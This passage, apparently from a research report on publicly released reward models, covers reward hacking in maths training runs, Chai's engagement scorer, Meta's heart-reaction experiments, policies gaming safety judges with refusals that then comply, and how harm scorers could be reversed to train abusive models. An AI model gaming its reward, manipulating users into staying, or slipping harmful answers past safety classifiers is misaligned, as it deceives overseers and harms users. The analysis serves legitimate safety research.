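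A version that needed less compute, which trained the existing scorer further on only the new examples, cut accuracy to 51.5%, close to guessing. The quality of the automatically generated examples is also a concern, because some of the supposedly good answers are refusals full of spelling mistakes, and a low score for those is partly justified. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that a policy won't learn to write garbled text if its starting model doesn't produce any, and they suggest having people check the examples.

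HARVE, the repair that accompanies RewardHackBench, needs no retraining. A scalar reward model multiplies the numbers in its internal state by a list of weights and adds the results to get a score. Suppose there are two numbers, with weights 2 and 1. A sound answer with the state (1.0, 0.2) scores 2.2, while a flawed one with the state (0.8, 1.0) scores 2.6. If the second number mainly reflects false confidence, changing its weight to zero gives scores of 2.0 and 1.6, so the sound answer now scores higher.

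Real models have thousands of such numbers, and the unwanted feature is spread across them. Liu, Bo and colleagues locate it by taking pairs of answers that the scorer gets wrong and averaging the difference between its internal states for the flawed answer and the sound one. They do this for each scorer's three or four weakest legal categories, then subtract the part of the weights that lies along the resulting directions. They subtract somewhat more than the whole of that part, so the edited scorers penalise the feature slightly.

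The paper reports an average improvement of 21.1 percentage points in the targeted categories, though the results in its main table average about 24. In the other categories, five of the eight scorers improved and three became slightly worse, by at most 1.9 points. Seven of the eight also did better on the hard part of RM-Bench, which suggests the edit removes more than the quirks of one benchmark. But the team did not train a policy against an edited scorer, and a policy trained that way might learn to exploit the scorer's other mistakes.

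Gadetsky and colleagues did test their approach in training. They built a process reward model without step labels or known answers, rather than repairing a scorer. They gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model about 13 solutions at a time, with a plus or minus sign after each step, and measured the probability it assigned to the signs. They then trained the process reward model to choose the error positions that made the whole set of signs most probable. For comparison, they trained a supervised version from the same base model and solutions, using human step labels.

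The team used each version to train three policies on harder school maths problems. The table gives average accuracy over three maths tests. For runs that collapsed into reward hacking, the accuracy comes from the last usable version of the policy.

| Policy | Reward for correct final answers | Supervised process reward | Unsupervised process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8, collapsed after several hundred iterations | 47.3, no collapse |
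| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Collapsed within 50 iterations | 54.3, no collapse |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Collapsed at about iteration 30 | 48.6, collapsed at about iteration 100 |

The unsupervised model held up better with all three policies, and the policies trained with it scored slightly higher than those rewarded for correct final answers. The reason is unclear, since the unsupervised model is less accurate at finding errors than the best supervised models. When Qwen2.5-7B gamed the supervised model, it wrote empty or nearly empty answers, much like the policy in the Berkeley team's Qwen run. With the unsupervised model, it wrote one sensible step and stopped. The common precaution of adding a reward for correct final answers on 10% of the problems did not keep Qwen2.5-Math-7B's run with the supervised model from failing. As a precaution with Rufus-Air, Amazon left training on a learned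 score until last.

Light selection would not have exposed these differences. Gadetsky and colleagues also had ten process reward models choose the best of eight answers, which involves a drift of only about 1.2. Their average accuracies all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, and the 7-billion-parameter models from Skywork and Qwen came first and second. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recommend a trial run of reinforcement learning before relying on a process reward model. Their own trials needed only a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and the Qwen run failed within 100 steps.

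## Chai's public scorer for keeping users talking

Chai Research runs an app on which users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In 2023 it published reward models that predict, from users' past behaviour, whether a reply will keep someone engaged. Chai had tested them on its own users by letting the models choose the chatbot's replies. People disagree about whether this score is worth raising, whereas everyone can agree that training has failed when a policy earns high scores from a maths scorer with wrong answers.

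### Labels taken from what users did

Chai argues that paid annotators would be expensive and also inaccurate, because it is harder to judge whether a reply is engaging than whether it is correct. But its logs record what each user did after each reply. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) turned these actions into labels in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*.

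Under the continuation rule, a reply counts as engaging if the user sent at least K messages after it. Under the retry rule, it counts unless the user pressed the button to request another version. The team also tried star ratings, but 84% of rated replies had the full four stars, and scorers trained on the ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%. The table applies the first two rules to an invented conversation, with K = 2.

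| Reply | What the user did next | Continued | Not retried | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept chatting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Asked for another version, then kept chatting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Sent two more messages | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Sent one more message | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, a friendly "good night" | Left | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The continuation rule gives a "good night" reply a low label because the user stops chatting, even if they had just said they were going to bed. Many labels are wrong because people stop chatting for reasons unrelated to the last reply. Chai relied on the volume of data to average out these errors. The app served over 70 million replies a day, and users retried about 20% of them.

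The dataset had 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply, so a single conversation appeared many times. The scorers are versions of GPT-2, an old and small language model, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Each one takes the recent conversation and a reply as input and estimates the probability that the reply's label is 1. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this number has a fixed meaning, though only for users who behave like Chai's.

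The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that the team had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. For each reply, the app sampled four candidates and sent the one the scorer rated highest (best-of-4). Sampling 16 instead lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but it cost more and risked delays, so the team settled on four. In a test, delaying replies by one second made conversations 3% shorter.

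### Longer conversations and returning users

To measure conversation length, Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new and existing users to the chatbot with or without a scorer and tracked them for at least 12 hours. A scorer trained on 12 million continuation labels made conversations 51% longer, while one trained on the same number of retry labels made them 21% longer. A tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while making the scorer ten times larger added five.

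The scorer also worked with Pygmalion, another fine-tuned version of GPT-J, though it had not been built for that chatbot. When neither chatbot used a scorer, Pygmalion's conversations were 16% longer than those of Chai's chatbot. Adding the scorer to Pygmalion raised that figure to 54%.

The paper's abstract gives a gain of up to 70%, but the largest gain in its detailed results is 54%, part of which came from changing the chatbot. The 70% figure may combine the 51% gain with the extra 14% from sampling 16 replies, which would come to about 72%. The paper also has an "X" in place of some numbers, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

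A second test compared using no scorer with using scorers trained on different labels. It lasted 30 days and used separate groups of at least 10,000 new users.

| Label the scorer learned | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not retried | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of new users would have returned without a scorer, a 30.3% increase means that about 13% did.

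The label that lengthened conversations most produced the smallest gain in returning users. The margins of error on the returning-user figures are about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is probably real, while the difference between the last two may be chance. Most of the gain in returning users could therefore have come from avoiding replies that people disliked, and little of it from longer chats. This weakens the case for Chai's practice of using conversation length as a quick substitute for retention, which takes a month to measure.

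### What a returning user shows

Chai calls retention its "north star metric", and counts new users as retained if they send at least one message on day 30. The company reasons that people talk longer and come back when they find the replies captivating. This is sensible evidence for entertainment, because users are best placed to judge whether a story is worth continuing. Pressing retry is also a direct complaint about a reply, and the scorer trained on retries did well on retention.

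Chai describes its app as a democratic platform on which users decide where their chats go. The company also has a financial reason to value engagement. Its *Applied Research* links improvements in Chai's AI to increases in both engagement and monetisation.

Critics object that people often return to things they would rather use less. A lonely user who chats until three in the morning and stops seeing friends produces the same labels as someone who enjoys an hour of storytelling. A reply can also earn a positive continuation label by making it awkward to leave. If a user says they are tired, "Sleep well" will probably end the conversation, while "You're leaving me already?" may draw two more messages. A scorer trained on enough such cases would learn to score the second reply higher.

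Chai's experiments can't settle this disagreement because they measured time spent and return visits, not how users fared. Chai could have begun to measure this by asking both groups a month later whether they were glad to have spent that much time on the app.

Scorers trained on ordinary preferences can also reward sycophancy. But a company can instruct its annotators to prefer a correct answer to a flattering one, while it can't control why a user keeps typing.

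### What Meta found when it optimised for user reactions

Meta has published two detailed accounts of training language models with scorers of this kind. It did not announce a release of the scorers' weights in either account, so these are not public reward models. Meta's results are still relevant to what anyone could expect from training a model against Chai's scorer.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies did, but users who gave hearts were more likely to be active in their second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained using the scorer, the scorer's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users.

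The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy. All three used the same helpfulness and safety rewards, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on the heart scorer.

| Weight on the heart scorer | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

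People often leave a heart as they say goodbye. The policy with the highest weight learned to say goodbye itself, sometimes in reply to every message, which Han and colleagues count as reward hacking. Both policies trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The scorer was also poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised proper refusals. The 28% gain was small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million replies.

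Chai's continuation label has the opposite effect, because it gives farewells a zero. Neither signal measures whether it was a good time for the conversation to end.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer project that produced 15 successive versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main scorer learned from trained annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. Smaller scorers predicted users' actions, including whether someone would write again within ten minutes. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, which are measures of how regularly people used the characters and how much active users did.

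Version 12 was the exception. A reward model based on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, while one based on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. Among real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%, so the version failed to raise engagement, whether or not more engagement would have been good for users. It also used far more emoji. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised, and now try to keep such win rates below 65%.

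Meta's findings on behavioural scorers give mixed support to Chai's approach. In a small study, the scorer that predicted continued conversation gave similar results to the annotator-trained scorer, which supports the idea that continuing is partly a sign of quality. Even so, Meta's team judged such scorers unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. Scores also depended on the mood of earlier messages and the type of conversation. Romantic role-play and requests for images, for instance, had very different shares of positive signals, so a scorer could predict well from the type alone, regardless of the reply. Meta kept two of these scorers, for continuing and for thumbs-up, but only to help select training examples.

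Best-of-4 is a similarly light use of the scorer. All four candidates answer the same message, so recognising the type of conversation is less help in ranking them, and choosing among so few keeps the replies close to the original chatbot's. But Irvine and colleagues described their method as a first step towards PPO, and anyone who downloads the weights can use them for reinforcement learning straight away.

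### What Chai released and who gained from it

Chai published the scorer *gpt2_base_retry_and_continue_12m_reward_model* on 3 February 2023, five weeks before Irvine and colleagues posted their paper. It also published *gpt2_base_retry_and_continue_5m_reward_model*, which was trained on less data, and *gpt2_xl_retry_and_continue_12m_reward_model*, which was built on the largest GPT-2. All three have a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC 4.0) that allows use and adaptation only for non-commercial purposes, so a rival companion app can't lawfully put them in a commercial product. The Jellywibble account, which also maintains Chai's repositories, later published *CHAI_alignment_reward_model* under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

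It is less clear what happened to the data. Irvine and colleagues wrote that they were releasing all the study's anonymised conversations and labels. A reward-model dataset that Chai (2023) posted that October has 49,600 rows, about a thousandth of the 50 million in the paper. Chai later promised in *Introducing*, its announcement of a new language model, never to expose users' chats to outside parties, which is hard to reconcile with the original plan.

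There is little evidence of outside use. Chai published its scorer *reward_models_100_170000000_cp_498032* without a description. It had 115 downloads in one month, and two other models have been fine-tuned from it. For one of these, *reward-model*, its creator anhnv125 gives the training settings but leaves the purpose and data blank. Some reuse probably served Chai itself. Chai promised entrants in a 2023 contest to build better chatbots access to its reward model, and it also invited developers to submit their own reward models.

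Companies with many users had little to gain from the weights. At 70 million replies a day, Chai's 12 million training examples amount to about four hours of traffic, and the smallest scorer has only 124 million parameters. An app with a thousandth of Chai's traffic could collect a million examples in about two weeks. By Chai's trend, a scorer trained on those would lengthen conversations by roughly 12 points less than one trained on 12 million. But it would have learned from the app's own users, while Chai never tested its scorer on another company's users, so the public weights might lose that advantage.

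Releasing the scorer therefore adds the most risk when a new app has no logs yet and ignores the licence. For everyone else, the paper is probably more useful than the weights, because it explains which labels to collect, how to combine them and how much data is needed. Chai could have published that advice without releasing a scorer.

Chai's public scorer lets researchers test the critics' worry directly, which Meta's papers don't. They could take conversations in which a user is about to leave, write one reply that lets the user go and another that tries to make them stay, and see which one the scorer rates higher. The smallest model would run on an ordinary laptop. None of the documented reuse is a study of this kind, and it may be too late to learn about the current app this way, because Chai has since introduced a newer reward model, which it credits with raising engagement by more than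 20%.

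## Scorers of harm and the risk of reversing them

Some people defend Chai's engagement score, but almost everyone agrees that a higher score from a harm scorer is bad. Developers use harm scorers to train policies to avoid harmful answers. A useful scorer must detect harm well, and anyone who has it can also use it to train a policy to produce the harm it detects. The best-documented public example is the cost model that a Peking University team released alongside its chat model, Beaver.

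### Separate labels for help and harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so an annotator who can give only one preference has to decide which matters more. Annotators agreed with one another 62% of the time when they gave a single preference. When they answered separate questions, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety.

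Annotators first checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, from offensive language to terrorism. They marked the answer safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The project's public dataset has about 334,000 of these safety labels and 362,000 comparisons on each scale. Most of the questions in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) came from a collection that people had written to provoke harmful answers. In the first release, a small chat model called Alpaca-7B wrote the answers, which averaged 61 words. Annotators marked 55% of the answers in the full dataset as unsafe.

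The annotation guide required annotators to ignore law and morality when ranking helpfulness. If a user asked for a crime plan, annotators were to rank the more detailed and practical plan higher. A policy trained only on the helpfulness scores could therefore become more harmful without anyone reversing a score. The method is safe only if developers use the two scorers together.

### A limit on harm

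The helpfulness scorer uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model gives higher numbers to more harmful answers, and its loss has two extra terms. For a more harmful answer a and a less harmful answer b, the loss is

−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s_a × C(a)) − log σ(s_b × C(b)),

where C is the cost and s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the model to rank the answers. The other two teach it to give unsafe answers positive costs and safe answers negative ones. Suppose an unsafe answer has a cost of 1.5 and a safe one has a cost of −0.5. The three terms are about 0.13, 0.20 and 0.47. The last is the largest because the safe answer is too close to zero, so training mainly pushes its cost down.

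In PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, unlike in an ordinary Bradley-Terry score. In the example on its model card, a friendly reply to "hello" gets −10.75, a safe score.

Dai and colleagues wanted the policy to earn as much helpfulness reward as possible while every answer stayed at or below zero cost. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every answer, so they limited the average instead:

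maximise the average of R, subject to (the average of C) + d ≤ 0.

R is the helpfulness score, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. The algorithm enforces the limit by training the policy on R − λC, where λ is the current weight on the harm score C. Suppose a harmful answer has R = 4 and C = 3, while a refusal has R = 1 and C = −4. The harmful answer scores higher when λ = 0.2 (3.4 to 1.8), but the refusal scores higher when λ = 1 (5 to 1).

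The algorithm adjusts λ during training:

log λ_new = log λ + α × λ × (average cost + d).

In the third round of training, d was 3, α was 0.04 and λ started at 1. An average cost of −1 would exceed the limit by 2 points and raise λ to about 1.08. An average of −5 would lower λ to about 0.92, giving helpfulness more weight in training.

The average cost can satisfy the limit even when some answers are harmful. If nine answers have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 10, the average is still −3.5. Later work has tried to address this problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor, HC-RLHF, that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and proposes its own method for balancing reward and cost without changing the policy's weights. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach to multimodal models.

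### What the cost model achieved and how the team released it

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new labels and training new scorers each time. On the team's own test prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final Beaver model. In human comparisons, Beaver's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which on the usual scale means beating Alpaca about 89% and 80% of the time. Alpaca was an easy model to improve, but the team also compared its method with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

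Ranking degrees of harm seems to have helped. Ji and colleagues also trained a policy with the cost model replaced by a set of classifiers that only detected the 14 categories. In GPT-4's evaluation, the better version of this policy beat Alpaca on harmlessness 64.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the policy trained with the cost model. A graded score shows which of two unsafe answers is less harmful, so a policy can improve gradually. For the same reason, it would give more guidance than a yes-or-no label to someone training a policy to be more harmful.

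The team released the cost model and the training data and code from all three rounds. Dai and colleagues warned that a bad actor could use the data to train a model with "reversed objectives", and strongly discouraged this. Ji and colleagues acknowledged that BeaverTails could in theory help someone train a harmful assistant, and condemned such use.

Both warnings concern the data, which is reasonable because anyone with the data could train a new cost model from a stronger base. BeaverTails has the same CC BY-NC 4.0 licence as Chai's first scorers, and the cost model's card also lists a non-commercial licence. These terms do little to stop someone from training a harmful model in private.

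Researchers also reverse the cost model for legitimate purposes. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) multiplied the model's output by minus one to get a harmlessness score, then used that score to relabel part of BeaverTails. Publishing a harmlessness scorer instead would have made no difference to misuse, because users could reverse its scores in the same way.

### Safety judges as rewards

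Developers no longer need to train a cost model to get a safety reward. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a commercial judge that takes a prompt and an answer and returns the probability that the answer is harmful. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability. Some of these prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, Peking University's later safety dataset. Each training run cost about $2 in judge fees.

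The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice with each kind of reward. HarmBench measures how often harmful requests succeed. For the last column, another language model compared the trained and original models' answers to ordinary requests.

| Reward on harmful prompts | HarmBench success, two runs | Wins against the original on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.7% | — |
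| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev's probability, with a helpfulness reward on other prompts | 1.7%, 3.3% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Jev's verdict as yes or no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Probability from WildGuard, an open safety classifier | 4.0%, 6.3% | 40.3%, 45.2% |

Rewarding both safety and helpfulness gave the best results, as with Safe RLHF. This worked less well on a Qwen policy, which became safer but stayed less helpful than the original and refused many more borderline requests.

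Policies can also game safety judges. Lee and colleagues used a separate judge to look for harmful answers that Jev had confidently rated as safe. With Jev's probability as the reward, these answers became rarer in all 11 runs, although four of the declines could be due to chance. With the yes-or-no reward, they increased by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, even though the HarmBench results improved. In one of the WildGuard runs, a second judge found that such answers rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers that caused the rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they asked for.

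Adding a second safety classifier may not help much, because classifiers miss many of the same answers. On a test with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers. Of those 30, WildGuard missed 16 and Llama Guard 3 missed 15. If Llama Guard 3's errors were unrelated to Jev's, it would have missed only about three. Some of these answers may be borderline. When two people labelled 200 answers from the end of training, they agreed only weakly, and none of the answers that Jev had confidently passed was labelled harmful by both.

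On that test, Jev confidently judged some harmful answers harmless but never confidently judged a harmless answer harmful. It was therefore more reliable at recognising harm than at certifying safety, which is worrying because a similar scorer could help someone seeking harmful answers. But Lee and colleagues did not train a policy towards harm, and such training might well have uncovered harmless answers, absent from the fixed test, that Jev would wrongly call harmful.

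### One accidental reversal and one deliberate one

In 2019 OpenAI reversed a learned reward by mistake while training a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue passages from books in a happy tone. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers chose the happiest of four continuations, under instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative. A code change then flipped the sign of the reward, and GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. In *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the emergency cord on Toyota's production lines.

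The text remained fluent because the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty was probably part of the overall reward, so it was reversed twice and ended up working normally. Had the bug reversed it only once, training would have rewarded drift, which usually leads to gibberish. Removing the penalty can also cause gibberish, even when the score has the correct sign. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a policy trained without the penalty wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

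The drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals normally used its software to search for useful molecules while penalising predicted toxicity. After a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to discuss misuse, it made the software reward toxicity instead, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Within hours, the software had generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. These molecules, none of which the company made, included a known chemical weapon and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

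Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the exercise as a warning. They also briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. One of their recommendations was to offer such models through an online service, which gives the owner more control over their use. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, points out that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect the search, but not whether the new molecules were toxic.

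### What a reversed harm scorer could teach

Both cases show that a reversed score can guide a search effectively, but neither involved a public scorer of harmful text. The comparison is weakest on the knowledge the scorer supplies. In the drug exercise, the rest of the search relied on the scorer's toxicity predictions. Beaver's cost model was trained on annotators' reactions to short answers by a weak chat model. It can detect that an answer looks dangerous, but it cannot supply instructions that the policy lacks. Training against it would mostly make the policy more likely to write things it could already write.

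The cost model would also be a poor guide to the worst harms. A version trained on all three rounds of data distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones with 86% accuracy, but ranked pairs by harmfulness with only 70% accuracy. BeaverTails annotators similarly agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Ji and colleagues also told annotators to leave correctness out of the helpfulness ranking. Beaver's two scorers are therefore unlikely to distinguish a workable plan from a convincing but useless one, and a policy trained towards high cost might learn to sound dangerous without getting better at helping anyone do harm.

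Insults and hateful propaganda can hurt people without being accurate or containing any expertise, and annotators can recognise them by reading them. OpenAI's accident is a close precedent for this kind of text. Training GPT-2 to produce offensive text required no new knowledge, only a score that singled out such text and a penalty that kept it fluent. Someone who only wants a model to stop refusing would also rely mainly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the cost model is strongest.

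A reversed cost model is less likely to reward nonsense than a reversed helpfulness scorer. The cost model is meant to give its highest scores to harmful text, and annotators following the safety rules would normally mark gibberish as harmless. Heavy training could still lead a policy to produce strange text that the cost model overrates, but someone misusing it could stop training early or keep a strong penalty for drift.

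The risk also depends largely on what a misuser could do without the scorer. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the alarm over the drug exercise unreasonable, partly because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. People can also remove safety training from open-weight language models without a reward model. A public cost model may therefore make little difference to someone who only wants a model that complies, though it could be more useful for making a model's text as offensive as possible.

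### Evidence of actual misuse

None of these works documents a malicious use of a public reward model. Dai, Ji and their colleagues say their data could be misused. The drug company ran an exercise with its own software, and OpenAI's case was an accident with a scorer it had trained.

This is only weak evidence that misuse is rare. A person who trained a harmful model in private would have little reason to name the scorer. Even if investigators found such a model, its answers might not reveal how it was trained, because other kinds of training can produce similar behaviour. Training code or logs that showed a policy being rewarded for high cost scores would be much stronger evidence of misuse.

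## Arguments for and against releasing reward models

The debate over publishing reward models began in the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when hardly any were public. Both sides therefore relied on predictions, some of which later releases have tested.

### The 2023 debate

*On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, a 2023 post on the web forum LessWrong, argued that release would reduce what researchers call the alignment tax, which includes the lost performance, development expense and delay that come with aligning a model. A developer with a free reward model would save money and time. Performance might also improve, because a public project could attract experts whose judgements no single company could collect. The post suggested, for example, that ChatGPT miscounted the syllables in haiku because too few poets had carefully rated its answers.

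The post also argued that release would let many more people look for flaws while the stakes were low, and would let the public see the values that shape future AI systems. It described the danger as small because language models get most of their capabilities from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, rather than from later tuning against a reward model. It took no firm position on releasing the most powerful language models.

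The prediction about cost has held up fairly well, since Amazon got useful training from a scorer it had not built. Volunteer experts seem to have mattered less than predicted in the post. NVIDIA organised its own pool of qualified annotators, and almost all of Skywork's 40 million pairs contain text written by language models. The argument about capabilities is reasonable, but a reward model can do harm without adding capabilities, as happened when OpenAI accidentally reversed the reward while training GPT-2.

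Commenters on the post expected developers to over-optimise public reward models, and one thought the backlash might cancel out the benefits. That commenter preferred releasing language models that a competent company had already trained against its reward model. This would spare others the risk of botching the training, but outsiders would still be unable to examine the reward model. Another comment compared the problem to search engine optimisation, with writers learning to phrase dishonest text so that reward models ranked it highly. In reply, someone proposed an open "training" reward model and a hidden "test" one. Over-optimisation did occur in at least the two maths runs where policies earned high rewards while solving almost no problems.

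In *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a 2023 post on his blog Interconnects, Lambert called for something short of full release: he wanted OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers query its reward models through an online interface. He described the reward model as a filter between what the base model has learned and what users see, and outsiders could not examine it. He also expected companies to start basing rewards on signals such as how often users regenerate an answer, as Chai was already doing.

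*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that outsiders can attack a closed chatbot by talking to it but cannot test a private reward model. If the company reuses the reward model, a flaw in it may also affect the next chatbot. The paper recommends open or partly open releases, and suggests comparing the scores of harmful and neutral texts and searching for strings with unexpectedly high or low scores.

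*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) mainly asks developers to disclose information, such as the loss function, how they handled disagreement between annotators, and the results of tests that included deliberate attacks. If publishing a detail could help people misuse AI, the developer could disclose it privately to an auditor. These disclosures would make private reward models more accountable without releasing any weights, but the public would have to trust the auditor about the details kept private.

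### How the labs responded

Most of the releases that followed came from other organisations, including Skywork, NVIDIA, Ai2 and several universities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have not released the reward models used to train their main chatbots, and none of them appears to offer researchers the general query access that Lambert wanted. OpenAI published the weights of its language model gpt-oss in 2025 but did not publish a reward model with them.

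Lambert guessed that the companies offered no access either because they thought nobody would use it or because they feared that competitors would use it to reproduce their models. The many studies of public reward models make the first guess unlikely today. The second is more plausible, because scores can serve as training labels. Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on labels from an NVIDIA reward model, and a competitor could do the same with a private one if it could submit enough queries.

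The LessWrong post also described competition as the main obstacle, but argued that companies exaggerated the threat, since few of their rivals could afford to train the largest language models. Lambert added that releasing reward models seemed to carry less commercial risk than releasing base models, since people were already training on the outputs of GPT-4 and Claude.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the additional risk that open models create compared with closed models, existing technology or another relevant baseline. Suppose 100 people try to build an abusive chatbot, and 60 would succeed without a particular release but 62 would succeed with it. The marginal risk of the release is two more abusive chatbots, even if all 62 successful builders use it.

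The table applies the framework's six steps to a public harm scorer that someone reverses to train a chatbot. The right-hand column is inferred from the cases in earlier sections and the general literature on open models.

| Step | Applied to a reversed harm scorer |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Someone with modest computing power trains an open language model to write abuse |
| Describe the existing risk | "Uncensored" versions of open language models are already public |
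| Describe the existing defences | Websites can moderate the text, and model hosts can remove the chatbot |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | No documented malicious use, though the scorer might make abuse more extreme |
| Ask how easily new defences could help | Moderators could use the same scorer to detect the text, but its maker cannot recall it |
| State the uncertainties | Private misuse leaves few traces, and no known experiment compares misuse with and without the scorer |

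Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had not completed all these steps. In their own preliminary analysis, they found that, as of early 2024, open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. Open models added much more to the risk from fake sexual images, because people could cheaply adapt an image model to depict a particular person. Different reward models would therefore need separate analyses, for example one for a model that rewards flattery and another for a model that rewards correct chemistry.

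The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used a stricter definition of marginal risk in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology, and greater than the risk from existing open models. The risk from most reward models meets the first condition to some extent, because nobody can monitor a reward model running on a private computer. It is less likely to meet the other two, because a chat model can do much the same job and each new reward model resembles several older ones.

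NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out future restrictions, and it recommended monitoring. Its report did not cover models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which excludes many public reward models, including most of Skywork's. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk.

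Judging each release only by its marginal risk can let the total risk build up. In the example above, a second release might raise the number of successful misusers from 62 to 64, and a third from 64 to 66. At that rate, the total would be 80 after ten releases. NTIA warns that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits, so a low marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to release a scorer.

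### What someone could use instead

The easiest substitute for a released reward model is a capable chat model told what to look for. The owner of a hosted chat model may refuse a harmful request or notice a pattern of them, but someone running an open model avoids both. A scalar reward model costs less per judgement, but Lee and colleagues paid little for their judge, which suggests that the saving may hardly matter to a small project.

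Someone with more skill can train a reward model on public preference data, swapping the chosen and rejected answers to teach it the opposite preferences, and build it on the same base model as the policy. Withholding a reward model's weights therefore gives only weak protection if the developer publishes its preference pairs. Withholding the pairs as well would protect more, but would make it much harder for researchers to trace a bias to its source.

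A third route, fine-tuning on examples, needs no scorer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistance fine-tuning in minutes. Fine-tuning on examples is simpler than reinforcement learning for someone who only wants a model to stop refusing. It is less useful when the person can recognise a good result but has few examples of one, or wants the model to improve on the examples. A scorer can help in both cases because it can rank new answers.

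These substitutes are weakest when a scorer contains information that outsiders cannot easily collect. Chai's scorer is the clearest case, because a chat model can only estimate which reply would keep Chai's users talking. Beaver's cost model is easier to replace, because its labels are public and many open safety classifiers serve a similar purpose.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

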